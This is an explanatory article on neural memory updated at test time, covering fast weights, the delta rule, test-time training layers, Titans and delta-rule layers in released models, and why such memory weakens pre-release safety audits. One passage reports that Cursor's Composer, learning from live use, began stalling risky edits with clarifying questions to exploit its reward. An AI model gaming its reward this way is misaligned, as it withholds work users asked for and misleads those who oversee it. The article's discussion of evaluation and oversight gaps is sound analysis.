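# Neural memory updated at test time, and whether it counts as memory or as weights

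## Where a language model keeps what it knows, and when it is tested

Neural memory updated at test time is a component of some language models that keeps changing while people use the model. It may be a small neural network, a matrix of numbers or a pool of stored vectors, and new text rewrites part of it. "Test time" means the period after training, when a model processes new inputs, and "test-time memory" is an umbrella term for all these designs. They are appealing because ordinary models retain very little of what users tell them. They also pose a problem for oversight, because developers and outside evaluators examine a model before its release and the memory acquires its contents afterwards.

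### Weights, activations and training

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. It does this by passing vectors (lists of numbers) through a stack of layers. The weights, or parameters, are the multipliers built into those layers. The activations are the intermediate results the layers compute from a particular input, so they change with the input. In 0.5 × 2 = 1, where 2 is the input, 0.5 is a weight and 1 is an activation.

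Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. The model makes a prediction, and a loss function measures how wrong it was. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose the right answer to the sum above was 3. The squared-error loss is (1 − 3)² = 4, and the gradient for the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. A learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.9, and the same input now gives 1.8, which is closer to 3. In a language model, the loss is larger when the model gave less probability to the actual next token, and each step adjusts billions of weights together.

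Inference is the use of a trained model. The model takes in text, its layers compute activations, and it outputs text. In a standard model, the weights don't change during this process, though users often assume they do. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the publication Transformer, points out that praising a chatbot during a conversation has no effect on its weights.

### One deadline, four places to keep it

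Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday, "My grant application is due on 14 March," and asks on Thursday how many days are left. The assistant can answer only if the date is still stored somewhere.

The simplest place to store a fact is a text note. Software around the model writes the deadline into a file or database, and on Thursday it pastes that line into the model's input. According to Transformer, Anthropic's AI assistant Claude keeps chat information in a separate database and consults it much as it would a web link or an attachment. Anyone with access to the file can read the note, which lasts until someone erases that line.

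During Monday's conversation, the date is also in the KV cache. In every attention layer, a standard transformer computes three vectors from each token: a key, a value and a query. The value is the stored content, the key is its label, and the query is the request used to look it up. The KV cache holds the keys and values of past tokens, with one entry per token in each layer, so that the system does not have to recompute them. If the user asks on Monday afternoon when the application is due, the model compares the new tokens' queries with the earlier tokens' keys and blends the values according to how well they match. The values from "14" and "March" should count heavily. An engineer who opened the cache would see only numbers, but each entry belongs to a known token, and the transcript that produced the numbers is ordinary text.

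The cache normally disappears with the session, or soon after. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) treats this as a central defect of existing models, which cannot effectively move what they pick up in context into longer-term storage. Deleting the deadline halfway through a session is slightly harder than erasing a note, because the model computed the entries for later tokens with the deadline in context, and they may carry traces of it. Removing it cleanly means cutting the sentence from the transcript and recomputing everything after it.

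In test-time memory, by contrast, the component that receives the sentence has its own weights, and the sentence changes them. The best-known example is Titans, a Google design. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a memory module, itself a deep neural network, that "actively learns and updates its own parameters as data streams in". The update is similar to the gradient step above but happens during inference. Afterwards, a query resembling "grant deadline" should return something close to "14 March".

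Such a memory stores the deadline as a change spread over numbers that also carry the user's holiday plans and whatever else was in the history, so no single entry holds it. The history is the full stream of inputs that produced the memory's present state. To learn what the memory contains, someone has to query it and interpret the result. How long the deadline lasts depends on the memory's persistence, which engineers choose. They can wipe the memory after one sequence, keep it across one user's sessions, or share a single memory among all users until they reset it. A full reset deletes the deadline along with everything else. Restoring an earlier copy and replaying the history without the sentence that gave the deadline would also work, if somebody had kept both the copy and the history. Titans also has a forgetting mechanism, but its purpose is to free capacity, and a user can't direct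 it at one particular fact.

The last place is the slow weights, the parameters that are set in training and stay unchanged during use. Monday's deadline could reach them only if the developer later collected the conversation and trained a new version on it. A single mention might well leave no retrievable trace. If it did leave one, the date would be stored in the same parameters as English grammar and the capital of France, and the new version would carry it to every user for as long as it stayed in service. Nobody can read a fact directly from those parameters, and deleting one is even harder. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts a harmful document in a retrieval system, which an operator can delete, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody can yet reliably remove. The developer can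 go back to an older version or retrain without the conversation, but both are blunt and costly.

Test-time memory does not fit well into the contrast between text and weights. Its contents are stored as weights, and single facts are as hard to edit there as in the rest of the model. But those contents sit in a separate component that an operator can reset without changing the rest of the model, which isn't possible for a fact stored in the slow weights.

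### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Developers of large models work in a fairly fixed order, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sums up as train, freeze (stop changing the weights), evaluate, deploy. They update the model in separate rounds, gathering feedback, training a new version, evaluating it and swapping it in.

The value of the evaluation depends on the model's weights staying frozen. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, users are supposed to receive the same model, so the findings hold until the next version. This requires some trust because, as the Initiative concedes, providers disclose little about how often they update the models behind their products.

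Freezing a model's weights makes tests of it repeatable. If a conversation leads the model to do something dangerous, an evaluator can run the same conversation on the same weights and study what happens. A model whose memory changes may respond differently to the same prompt on different days, and the cause may be a history the evaluator has never seen. Freezing doesn't make testing complete, because a frozen model's behavior still depends on the text it is given, and no evaluator can try every text.

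Freezing the weights also prevents users from damaging the model. Transformer notes that if a model updated on every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would eventually make it lose its original training. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because new learning overwrites old learning stored in the same weights.

The pre-release audit consists of the tests that a developer or an outside body runs on the frozen model, together with any inspection of its internals. Much of it is behavioural, with testers giving the model tasks and questions and grading what it does. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company's page on its alignment team's work, describes testing whether models stay honest and harmless "under a broad range of circumstances", and in October 2026 the team published a report on unintended actions it had observed during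 evaluations and internal use. In red-teaming, the adversarial version, experts press the model with increasingly sophisticated requests to test, for example, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and record how much dangerous information it gives.

Inspecting a model's internals is the least settled part. Researchers try to explain how a model produces its behaviour by identifying features (directions in the activations that correspond to concepts) and circuits (groups of components that jointly carry out some function). The resulting map of circuits describes one set of weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees promise in this work but observes that current methods describe a static system.

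Outside scrutiny has grown during 2026. In September, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to having external evaluators embedded in the company. Release has also become a point of control. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. Such a pause is a strong measure against a danger already present in the weights, but it does not control changes that occur after release.

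The four places where the deadline could be stored differ in whether they are audited and how easily people can read them. Text notes are not audited, since they do not exist yet when the audit takes place, but anybody can read them later. Slow weights are opaque, but they have been audited. The KV cache is unaudited and numerical, but it is short-lived and comes with a transcript. The concern about test-time memory is that it may be as opaque as weights but, unlike them, unaudited. Whether it is depends on how long the memory lasts, how much of it people can read, and whether its contents can change what the model does or only what it can recall.

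### Whether any widely used model learns from live use

Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, a legal analysis, that as of December 2025 no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use the way a human brain does. This ability is usually called continual learning. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

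The statement still appears to hold. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a blog post of 27 October 2026, describes large language models as "largely static" once deployed, with a fixed knowledge cutoff, and proposes a "sleep" phase in which a model would work new facts into its long-term knowledge. Ali Behrouz and Mirrokni, who wrote the post, are promoting a solution and so have some reason to stress the problem, and "largely" allows for exceptions. Still, they work at one of the companies most likely to have deployed a model that keeps learning. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a commentary for practitioners, likewise treats routine weight updates as something most teams don't do yet. It describes the obstacle as one of trust as well as tooling, because a team would first need good answers on data poisoning, regression testing, auditability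 and rollback, among other things.

Quartz (2026) reported that the startup Engram launched in June 2026 with $98 million in funding and early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI firm Harvey. Two of its six co-founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, explain the method in *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The company trains a separate model for each team on the team's documents and interactions, mostly using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a base model. An Engram model might therefore give the grant deadline without looking it up. But Biderman admits that facts that change all the time, as deadlines do, are hard to imprint into weights. The method also requires direct access to the weights, so it is easiest with open models.

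AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* lists Engram's work with Notion and Harvey as in development and its Microsoft 365 project as a pilot. It also describes Cartridges, earlier academic work behind the company, which trains a compact, reusable attention cache for a whole collection of documents. This is a KV cache in form, but training produces it, so the line between stored context and learned parameters was already blurred before test-time memory. With more conventional services, customers change the weights deliberately. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) presents a tool for people to fine-tune models on their own data, running the training themselves and judging the results by their own standards.

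The nearest thing to an exception comes from Cursor, which makes a coding assistant and was already updating its Tab model several times a day when Wilf-Townsend wrote. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company extended the practice to Composer, its coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), turns users' responses into reward signals, and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of evaluations and deploys it if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

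Live learning also taught Composer some bad habits. At one point the model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Composer is a specialised model, so it does not contradict the statement about general-purpose models. It can also still be tested before each release, though the cycle is much faster. About every five hours, there is a new fixed set of weights to test. The stated purpose of Cursor's evaluations is to catch significant regressions, which is narrower than a full audit. A Titans-style memory has no such pause for testing unless its designers add one. It changes during inference, in the middle of a user's document, and the next answer already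 uses the changed memory.

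## Fast weights, the delta rule and test-time training layers

The idea of weights that change during use is decades older than the transformer. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut, who were interested in retraining a model, studied a network in which each connection's weight was the sum of two weights, one of which learned faster than the other. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's systems of 1991 to 1993, a slow network, trained by ordinary gradient descent, read the input and computed changes to the weights of a fast network. The fast weights worked as a short-term memory because their values depended on what the system had read so far.

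*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) recounts this history and connects it to modern language models. Schmidhuber is describing his own work, so the account of who came first deserves some caution, but anyone can check the algebra. The paper acknowledges that similar associative memories go back much further. Their designers fixed in advance which patterns to link and how, whereas in Schmidhuber's systems training determined what to store and under which label.

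### The additive write

In today's terms, the slow weights compute a key k and a value v from each token, and the fast weights form a matrix M. The simplest way to store the pair is to add it:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The product vkᵀ, called an outer product, is a grid of every number in v times every number in k. To read the memory, the layer multiplies the matrix by a query, which gives Mₜqₜ. If M holds a single pair, the result is v times the dot product of k and q, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. When k and q have length 1, a query that points the same way as k has a dot product of 1 with it and returns v, while a query at right angles to k has a dot product of 0 and returns a vector of zeros.

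Schlag and colleagues showed that a transformer's attention layer does the same thing once one step is taken out of it. Before standard attention blends the values, it passes the scores for how well the query matches each key through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares adding up to 1. The softmax needs the individual scores, so the layer has to keep the whole KV cache. Without the softmax, the output is

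v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q

The sum in the right-hand brackets doesn't involve the query, so the layer can add each new key-value pair's outer product to it and then discard the pair. This method, called linear attention, keeps one matrix whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. Practical versions usually transform the keys and queries first and may rescale the output, but they still update the matrix by adding outer products.

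The saving in space has a drawback. Suppose the user who told the assistant on Monday about a grant application due on 14 March adds that a report is due on the 20th. Both are deadlines, so their keys will probably be similar. If the grant's key is (1, 0) and the report's is (0.6, 0.8), each has length 1 and their dot product is 0.6. Real values are vectors, but using the single numbers 14 and 20 keeps the arithmetic short and makes M a row of two numbers.

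M starts at zero, so the first write makes it 14 × (1, 0) = (14, 0). The second adds 20 × (0.6, 0.8) = (12, 16), so M becomes (26, 16). Reading with the grant's key now returns 26, which is too high by 12, or six-tenths of the report's 20. Reading with the report's key returns 26 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.8 = 28.4, which is too high by 8.4, or six-tenths of the grant's 14.

Only keys at right angles to each other avoid this mixing, and a space of d dimensions has room for at most d of them. Once a text has more than d things to store, some retrieval error is unavoidable. Additive writes also mishandle corrections. If the user says the grant deadline has moved from 14 to 21 March, the write adds 21 to the 14 already stored under the same key, and the memory returns 35.

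### Writing only the error

Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive write with a version of the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published in 1960. The layer first reads what the memory already returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + b(vₜ − Mₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The number b is the write strength. The model computes it from each token, and it lies between 0 (write nothing) and 1 (replace the old value completely, if the key has length 1).

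With b = 1, the first write again sets M to (14, 0). Before the second write, the memory returns 14 × 0.6 = 8.4 for the report's key, so the error is 20 − 8.4 = 11.6. The layer adds 11.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to M, which becomes (20.96, 9.28).

| Write rule | Grant (should be 14) | Report (should be 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26 | 28.4 |
| Delta rule, b = 1 | 20.96 | 20 |

The memory now returns the exact value for the report. Its value for the grant is still wrong, but by less than before. If the user had moved the grant deadline to the 21st before mentioning the report, the rule would have computed an error of 7 and corrected the entry to 21.

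So the delta rule gets the newest entry right but makes older entries that resemble it less accurate. The matrix (14, 14.5) returns both dates exactly, and the rule would approach it if the layer wrote the two pairs repeatedly in turn. After another round, the layer would return 16.5 for the grant, and after a third, 14.9. In use, however, the model normally goes through its text only once.

The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent. Let the loss be half the squared distance between what the memory returns and what it should return, ½‖Mk − v‖². Its gradient with respect to M is (Mk − v)kᵀ. A step of size b against that gradient gives

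M − b(Mk − v)kᵀ = M + b(v − Mk)kᵀ

which is the delta rule. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, add a condition: the step clears out the old content under a key completely only when its size is 1 divided by the key's squared length. The keys in the example have length 1, so b = 1 meets it.

The additive write comes from the same loss. If the layer computes every gradient as though the memory were still empty, Mk is zero and each step adds vkᵀ. *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that linear attention and the delta rule are both gradient descent on the same error, but only the delta rule takes account of what earlier steps stored.

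### A small network in place of the matrix

If writing to memory is a training step, the memory doesn't have to be a single matrix. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) built on this idea in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*. They started with the recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size hidden state from one token to the next as its only summary of the text. They made the hidden state a small model with weights W, updated it with a gradient step, and called the result a test-time training (TTT) layer.

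For each token, the layer computes a key, a value and a query with three matrices of slow weights. It feeds the key to the inner model and measures the squared distance between the output and the value. It then takes one gradient step on the inner model's weights, W, to reduce that distance, feeds the query to the updated inner model, and passes the new output to the rest of the network.

These steps on W are the inner loop. The outer loop is ordinary training before release, and it sets everything else, including the three matrices, the starting value of W and the rule that fixes the learning rate for each token. This requires differentiating through the inner updates, which means taking gradients of gradients. Because the outer loop optimizes next-token prediction, it shapes the keys and values so that storing them improves prediction, without an engineer deciding what to store.

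Sun and colleagues tested two inner models. TTT-Linear uses a single matrix, and TTT-MLP uses a two-layer network like those in transformers (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), with a middle layer four times as wide as its input. Both include a normalisation step for stability. They trained models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba, a leading recurrent design. With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear did about as well as either. With 8,000, both TTT versions predicted text better than Mamba. On books, with up to 32,000 tokens of context, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while the predictions of the TTT models and the transformer kept improving.

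For the same amount of computation, TTT-MLP was worse than TTT-Linear on short texts and better on long ones, where there was enough material to fill the larger memory. It was also slow, because the chip has to keep moving a larger state in and out of its own memory. Sun and colleagues left open whether the benefits would ever outweigh the slowness.

### Updates in chunks, and a fixed starting point

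A deeper cause of the slowness is that each update depends on the one before it. The gradient for token 100 depends on the weights after token 99, which depend on the weights after token 98, and so on, while modern chips are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. With a single matrix and the delta rule, the state at the end of a chunk of text is a linear function of the state at its start, so software can compute all the steps in the chunk together and get exactly the same answer as processing the tokens one at a time. This method doesn't work with an MLP, because the function is no longer linear.

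Sun and colleagues settled for an approximation in which they processed tokens in groups of 16 and computed every gradient in a group with the weights from the group's start. Smaller groups made predictions more accurate but computation slower. In their smallest model, switching from computing all gradients at the initial weights to using groups of 16 cut perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single change they made.

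Later designs use much bigger chunks. Large-Chunk TTT (LaCT) updates its memory once every few thousand tokens and reads with the weights from before the current chunk. A deadline mentioned a few hundred tokens ago may therefore not be in the memory yet. These models also use ordinary attention over a sliding window of recent text, which gives them access to tokens the memory doesn't yet contain.

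*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that gets closer to token-by-token updates. It starts with an estimate of the gradients for the whole sequence, computes in parallel the weights those gradients would produce, uses the weights to correct the estimate, and repeats. On 4,000 tokens, two rounds matched the accuracy of TTT-MLP's approximation while running 32 times as fast. A full model of 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times as fast. When the model generates text, it uses the exact update for every token.

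*ParaTTT* also writes out something that is only implicit in many other designs. Each weight matrix in the memory is a sum of two parts:

Wₜ = W₀ + ΔWₜ

Training sets W₀, which is then the same for every user and text. The inner loop changes only ΔW, which starts each sequence at zero. Before each write, the layer shrinks ΔW slightly, so forgetting moves the memory back towards W₀. This is convenient for an auditor because the developer can test W₀ before release and return to it later by setting ΔW to zero.

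Long runs of updates can move the weights far from that starting point. In *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that LaCT memories drifted from chunk to chunk in models that reconstruct moving three-dimensional scenes from images, producing ghostly artefacts. They added a correction that pulls the more important weights back towards an "anchor". With four chunks of input, one version of the correction raised a standard measure of image quality from 26.9 to 30.0. They tried using the initial weights as the anchor, but recommend a running average of recent weights. This makes the memory steadier but doesn't hold it near the version that shipped, because the anchor moves too.

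Researchers have not settled whether a network makes a better memory than a matrix. Loo and colleagues report that their model has lower perplexity and better recall than Gated DeltaNet, a refined delta-rule layer, at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) varied the components of TTT one at a time and found that a single nonlinear step helped but that deeper memories tended to do worse. Their best version, at up to 1.45 billion parameters, matched Gated DeltaNet but did not beat it.

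Li and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that a larger memory can hold more but may need more than one pass through the data to fill it well. They fitted both a matrix and a two-layer network to keys and values from a trained transformer. After one pass, the matrix could have the lower error, but with small chunks the network had the lower error by the sixteenth. They also found that a language model with a nonlinear memory retrieved planted facts 37.9% of the time when it computed all updates from the starting weights, and 28.3% when each update took account of earlier ones. Sun and colleagues saw the opposite effect, though with different inner networks and chunk sizes. Training each of the memory's two layers separately, with its own delta rule, raised the figure to 50.5%. A transformer with full attention scored 72.4%.

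### Training through the final prediction

In all these designs, each memory layer has its own objective, which is to return the right value for a key. This is a proxy for good next-token prediction, which is what developers want. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) removes the proxy. The model reads a stretch of text, computes its next-token prediction loss, and adjusts its weights by gradient descent on that loss. The inner loop therefore has the same objective as ordinary language-model training, and the memory no longer needs separate keys and values.

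Updating a model's weights as it reads works poorly if the model was trained normally. Tandon and colleagues tested this on a toy transformer without attention, which can see only the current token, and the updates barely improved its predictions. They then added an outer training loop that ran the updates on each training text and adjusted the starting weights to minimise the resulting loss. With these starting weights, the toy model did almost as well as a model with full attention. The outer loop had produced weights that were a good starting point for learning, which are not necessarily weights that predict well without updates.

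The full design is close to a standard transformer. Attention covers a sliding window of 8,000 tokens, and the model takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens. These steps update only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. The attention, embedding and normalisation layers stay frozen because updating them made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also has a second, static MLP, which Tandon and colleagues call "safe" storage for knowledge from pre-training. During generation, the model takes another step each time its new tokens fill a batch, so it trains on its own output as well as the user's input.

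The largest version had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 164 billion tokens. It kept a constant advantage in prediction loss over a transformer with full attention at context lengths up to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as the text grew longer. At 128,000 tokens, it processed text 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an Nvidia H100 chip. In a smaller 760-million-parameter model, replacing the key-value exercise with the final prediction loss reduced the loss from 2.819 to 2.806. With the updates switched off, the loss was 2.825, so most of the benefit of test-time training in that comparison came from the change of objective.

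The results on recall are much worse. Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. At 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99% of the time and the end-to-end model 6%. A model with the sliding window and no test-time memory scored 7%. The window covers 8,000 of the 128,000 tokens, or about 6%, so both models probably found the passkey when it was inside the window and almost never otherwise. The memory improved prediction throughout the text but did not improve recall of an exact string. If a user mentioned the grant deadline 50,000 tokens ago, the model probably could not give the date, even though that passage had changed the weights that produced the answer.

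### Delta-rule layers in released models

The experiments above stop at 3 billion parameters, but some of the largest models with downloadable weights now depend on the delta rule, in two refined forms. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole matrix by a number between 0 and 1 before each write, so that old content fades. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has a separate fading rate for each dimension of the key, so it can keep some kinds of content while dropping others. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a review, shows that Kimi Delta Attention becomes the Gated DeltaNet rule when all the rates are equal. Both still use a single strength for each write.

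Alibaba's Qwen3-Next came out on 11 September 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking* (2025). Qwen's model card describes a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, released the same year, uses its own variant of Gated DeltaNet in the same ratio. The technical report *Kimi Linear* states that the model outperforms full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. Kimi's model card reports that the design reduces the KV cache by up to 75%, as expected if three in four layers no longer need one.

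| Model | Released | Total parameters | Delta-rule layers | Other attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion | 36 | 12 |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | 48 billion | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.5 (largest) | by February 2026 | 397 billion | 45 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 320 billion | 34 | 11 |

At first it wasn't clear that this would work at scale. Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, notes that Qwen3-Next did worse than Alibaba's older and much smaller Qwen3 32B, though it had also been trained on less than half as much text. Layer counts from SemiAnalysis show that Qwen3-Next's successor kept the design at five times the size, and Marie took this as evidence that Gated DeltaNet can scale. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear and, at its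 release, by far the biggest open-weight model. K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, keeps all 69 delta-rule layers. The design has also spread to other developers, including the Chinese company Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3-Flash uses Moonshot's version of the layer (Raschka, *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*).

All these models keep some attention layers, which can look up individual tokens in a way that a fixed-size matrix can't. The memory is also small in the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Its model card lists 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, each with 32 value heads (parallel units with their own matrices) of dimension 128, so about 12.6 million numbers change during use, equal to 0.14% of the model's size. Each matrix can store at most 128 keys without interference between them. In the 760-million-parameter version of the end-to-end model, by contrast, 88 million numbers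 change, nearly 12% of the total.

Although these layers are widely used, their matrix starts empty with each new sequence, so it normally lasts only as long as a KV cache would. Their use therefore doesn't mean that popular models now learn from their users. Providers do save the matrix in one situation, when many requests open with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or a codebase. A server can store the matrix as it stands after that text and reload it for the next request. Kimi (2026) reports that its delta-rule layers posed new problems for this kind of caching and that it built a version to handle them. More than 90% of the input on its coding workloads now comes from the cache. Saving and reloading a test-time memory is therefore already routine, although in this case every request still includes the text that produced it.

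## Titans and its successors: memory written by surprise

A test-time training layer writes each token into its memory with a plain gradient step. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, Google Research, 2025) keeps that step and adds momentum, which carries part of each write over to the next tokens, and a forgetting gate, which shrinks older contents. The memory should change most when an input differs from what it already holds. This idea comes from the psychological finding that people remember surprising events better than routine ones.

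### One write, step by step

The memory M is a small multilayer perceptron that returns the vector M(kₜ) for the key kₜ of token t. Its loss is the one used in a TTT layer, the squared distance from the value vₜ:

ℓₜ = ‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this loss, ∇ℓₜ, the surprise. Their text describes it as a gradient "with respect to the input", but the update needs the gradient with respect to the memory's weights. Two equations then produce the new memory:

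Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓₜ

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S is the change that the layer adds to the memory's weights at this token. It combines a fraction η (eta) of the previous change with a new gradient step of size θ (theta). The layer erases a share α (alpha) of the old weights before it adds S. Both η and α lie between 0 and 1.

The model uses slow weights to compute η, θ and α for each token. In training it can therefore learn to drop the carried-over change when the subject switches (η near 0), keep old contents (α near 0) or erase the memory (α near 1). With η and α at zero and a single matrix for M, the rule reduces to the delta rule.

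The layer reads the memory by computing M(qₜ) from the token's query qₜ, which changes no weights. But the tokens of a question also go through the write step, so asking a Titans model a question alters its memory unless the question is run on a copy.

A memory made of one number shows how the parts interact. Suppose every key is 1, so the memory returns M and the gradient is 2(M − v). M and S start at 0, and the gates stay at η = 0.5, θ = 0.25 and α = 0.1. The first three tokens have the value 1, and the fourth has the value −1.

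| Token | Value | Gradient | Change S | Memory M afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.275 | 1.13 |
| 4 | −1 | 4.26 | −0.93 | 0.09 |

By the third token, the memory M is close to its target, and the new gradient alone would add only 0.025. Momentum adds another 0.25 and pushes M past the target. The fourth token contradicts what M holds, so it produces the largest gradient and reverses nearly all of the change made by the first three.

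Momentum also delays the recovery. If a fifth token brings the value 1 again, half of the previous change carries over (−0.46) and cancels the new correction (+0.46), leaving M at 0.07. A sixth such token then raises it to 0.52. A trained model could avoid the delay by setting η to 0 at the fifth token, which would bring M back to 0.54 immediately.

The memory therefore changes most when an input contradicts what it returns for that input's key, and some of the effect carries over to the tokens that follow. Repetition adds little. In their Google post on the design, Behrouz and colleagues give the example of a banana peel turning up in a financial report. The example is slightly misleading, because the gradient measures the memory's error, which has no direct connection with how odd a text would seem to a person. The first token in the table is ordinary, and its gradient is −2 only because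 the memory was empty. The change also depends on the step size θ, and when θ is near 0, even a large gradient barely changes the memory.

Under the equations, surprising inputs can fade from memory, although the same post describes them as going into "permanent" storage. At α = 0.1, anything the layer doesn't rewrite loses half its strength about every seven tokens, so a useful model has to keep α far smaller for most of a text. Forgetting also shrinks the weights the memory started with towards zero, and after a long enough text very little of them may be left. The memory in *ParaTTT* instead fades back to its starting point.

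For speed, Behrouz and colleagues compute gradients in chunks, as Sun and colleagues did, but they keep separate gates for every token.

### Context, gate or layer

Titans is a family of designs that differ in how they connect the memory to attention. In "memory as a context", the model splits the text into segments and uses each new segment to query the memory. Attention then processes the retrieved vectors alongside the segment, like extra tokens. If the user asks about a grant deadline mentioned several segments ago, attention can use or ignore whatever the memory returns. The output of attention then updates the memory, so attention also filters what the model stores.

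"Memory as a gate" runs two branches in parallel and combines their outputs with a gate. In one branch the input updates the memory directly, while the other applies attention to a sliding window of recent text. "Memory as a layer" passes the text through the memory first, then applies attention to the result. Most hybrid models stack their layers this way, but it gives attention no separate access to the original text. Behrouz and colleagues also tested the memory without attention.

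During use, gradient steps update only the memory's weights and the running change S. The projections that make keys, values and queries stay fixed, as do the attention layers' weights, the weights that compute the gates, and a set of learned vectors that the model places in front of every input. These vectors, called "persistent memory", hold general knowledge about the task, not memories of users. Before release, a developer can therefore examine the rule that will update the memory, but not what the memory will contain a month later.

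### Small models and long texts

The Titans models have 170 million to 760 million parameters. Behrouz and colleagues trained the largest on 30 billion tokens and the others on 15 billion, in sequences of 4,000 tokens. The first version of the paper promised results from larger models in the next. Its figures for the 760-million-parameter models are:

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | Average accuracy on eight reasoning tests |
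|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 25.21 | 48.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 21.18 | 49.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 19.88 | 51.4% |
| Titans memory alone | 20.04 | 51.5% |
| Titans, memory as context | 19.93 | 52.5% |
| Titans, memory as gate | 18.61 | 52.5% |
| Titans, memory as layer | 19.07 | 50.9% |

Titans leads its best rival by about one percentage point in accuracy, though the layer version falls behind that rival. Differences in recall are much larger. In one test, the model has to find a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of filler, four times the length of its training texts. The memory alone succeeded 80.2% of the time and the context version 97.4%, compared with 4.4% for an earlier TTT model, 5.4% for DeltaNet and 0% for Mamba 2. This is the most striking result in the paper because fixed-size memories usually fail at exact recall.

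The claim about millions of tokens rests on BABILong, a benchmark in which a model must combine facts scattered through a very long document. A small Titans model, fine-tuned for the benchmark, outperformed GPT-4. It also beat a Llama model that could search the document and had 8 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the Titans model. Titans kept working beyond 2 million tokens. The comparison favours Titans, because the large models were not fine-tuned for the benchmark, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

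The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS in 2025 makes weaker claims. The first version called Titans more effective than transformers and recent recurrent models, and gave the 2-million figure. The NeurIPS abstract calls Titans "effective compared to baselines" and says it can scale to a "larger context window", without giving a number. It also drops DNA modelling from the list of tasks and no longer mentions fast inference. Google's December 2025 post still repeats the 2-million figure, the DNA tests and the win over GPT-4.

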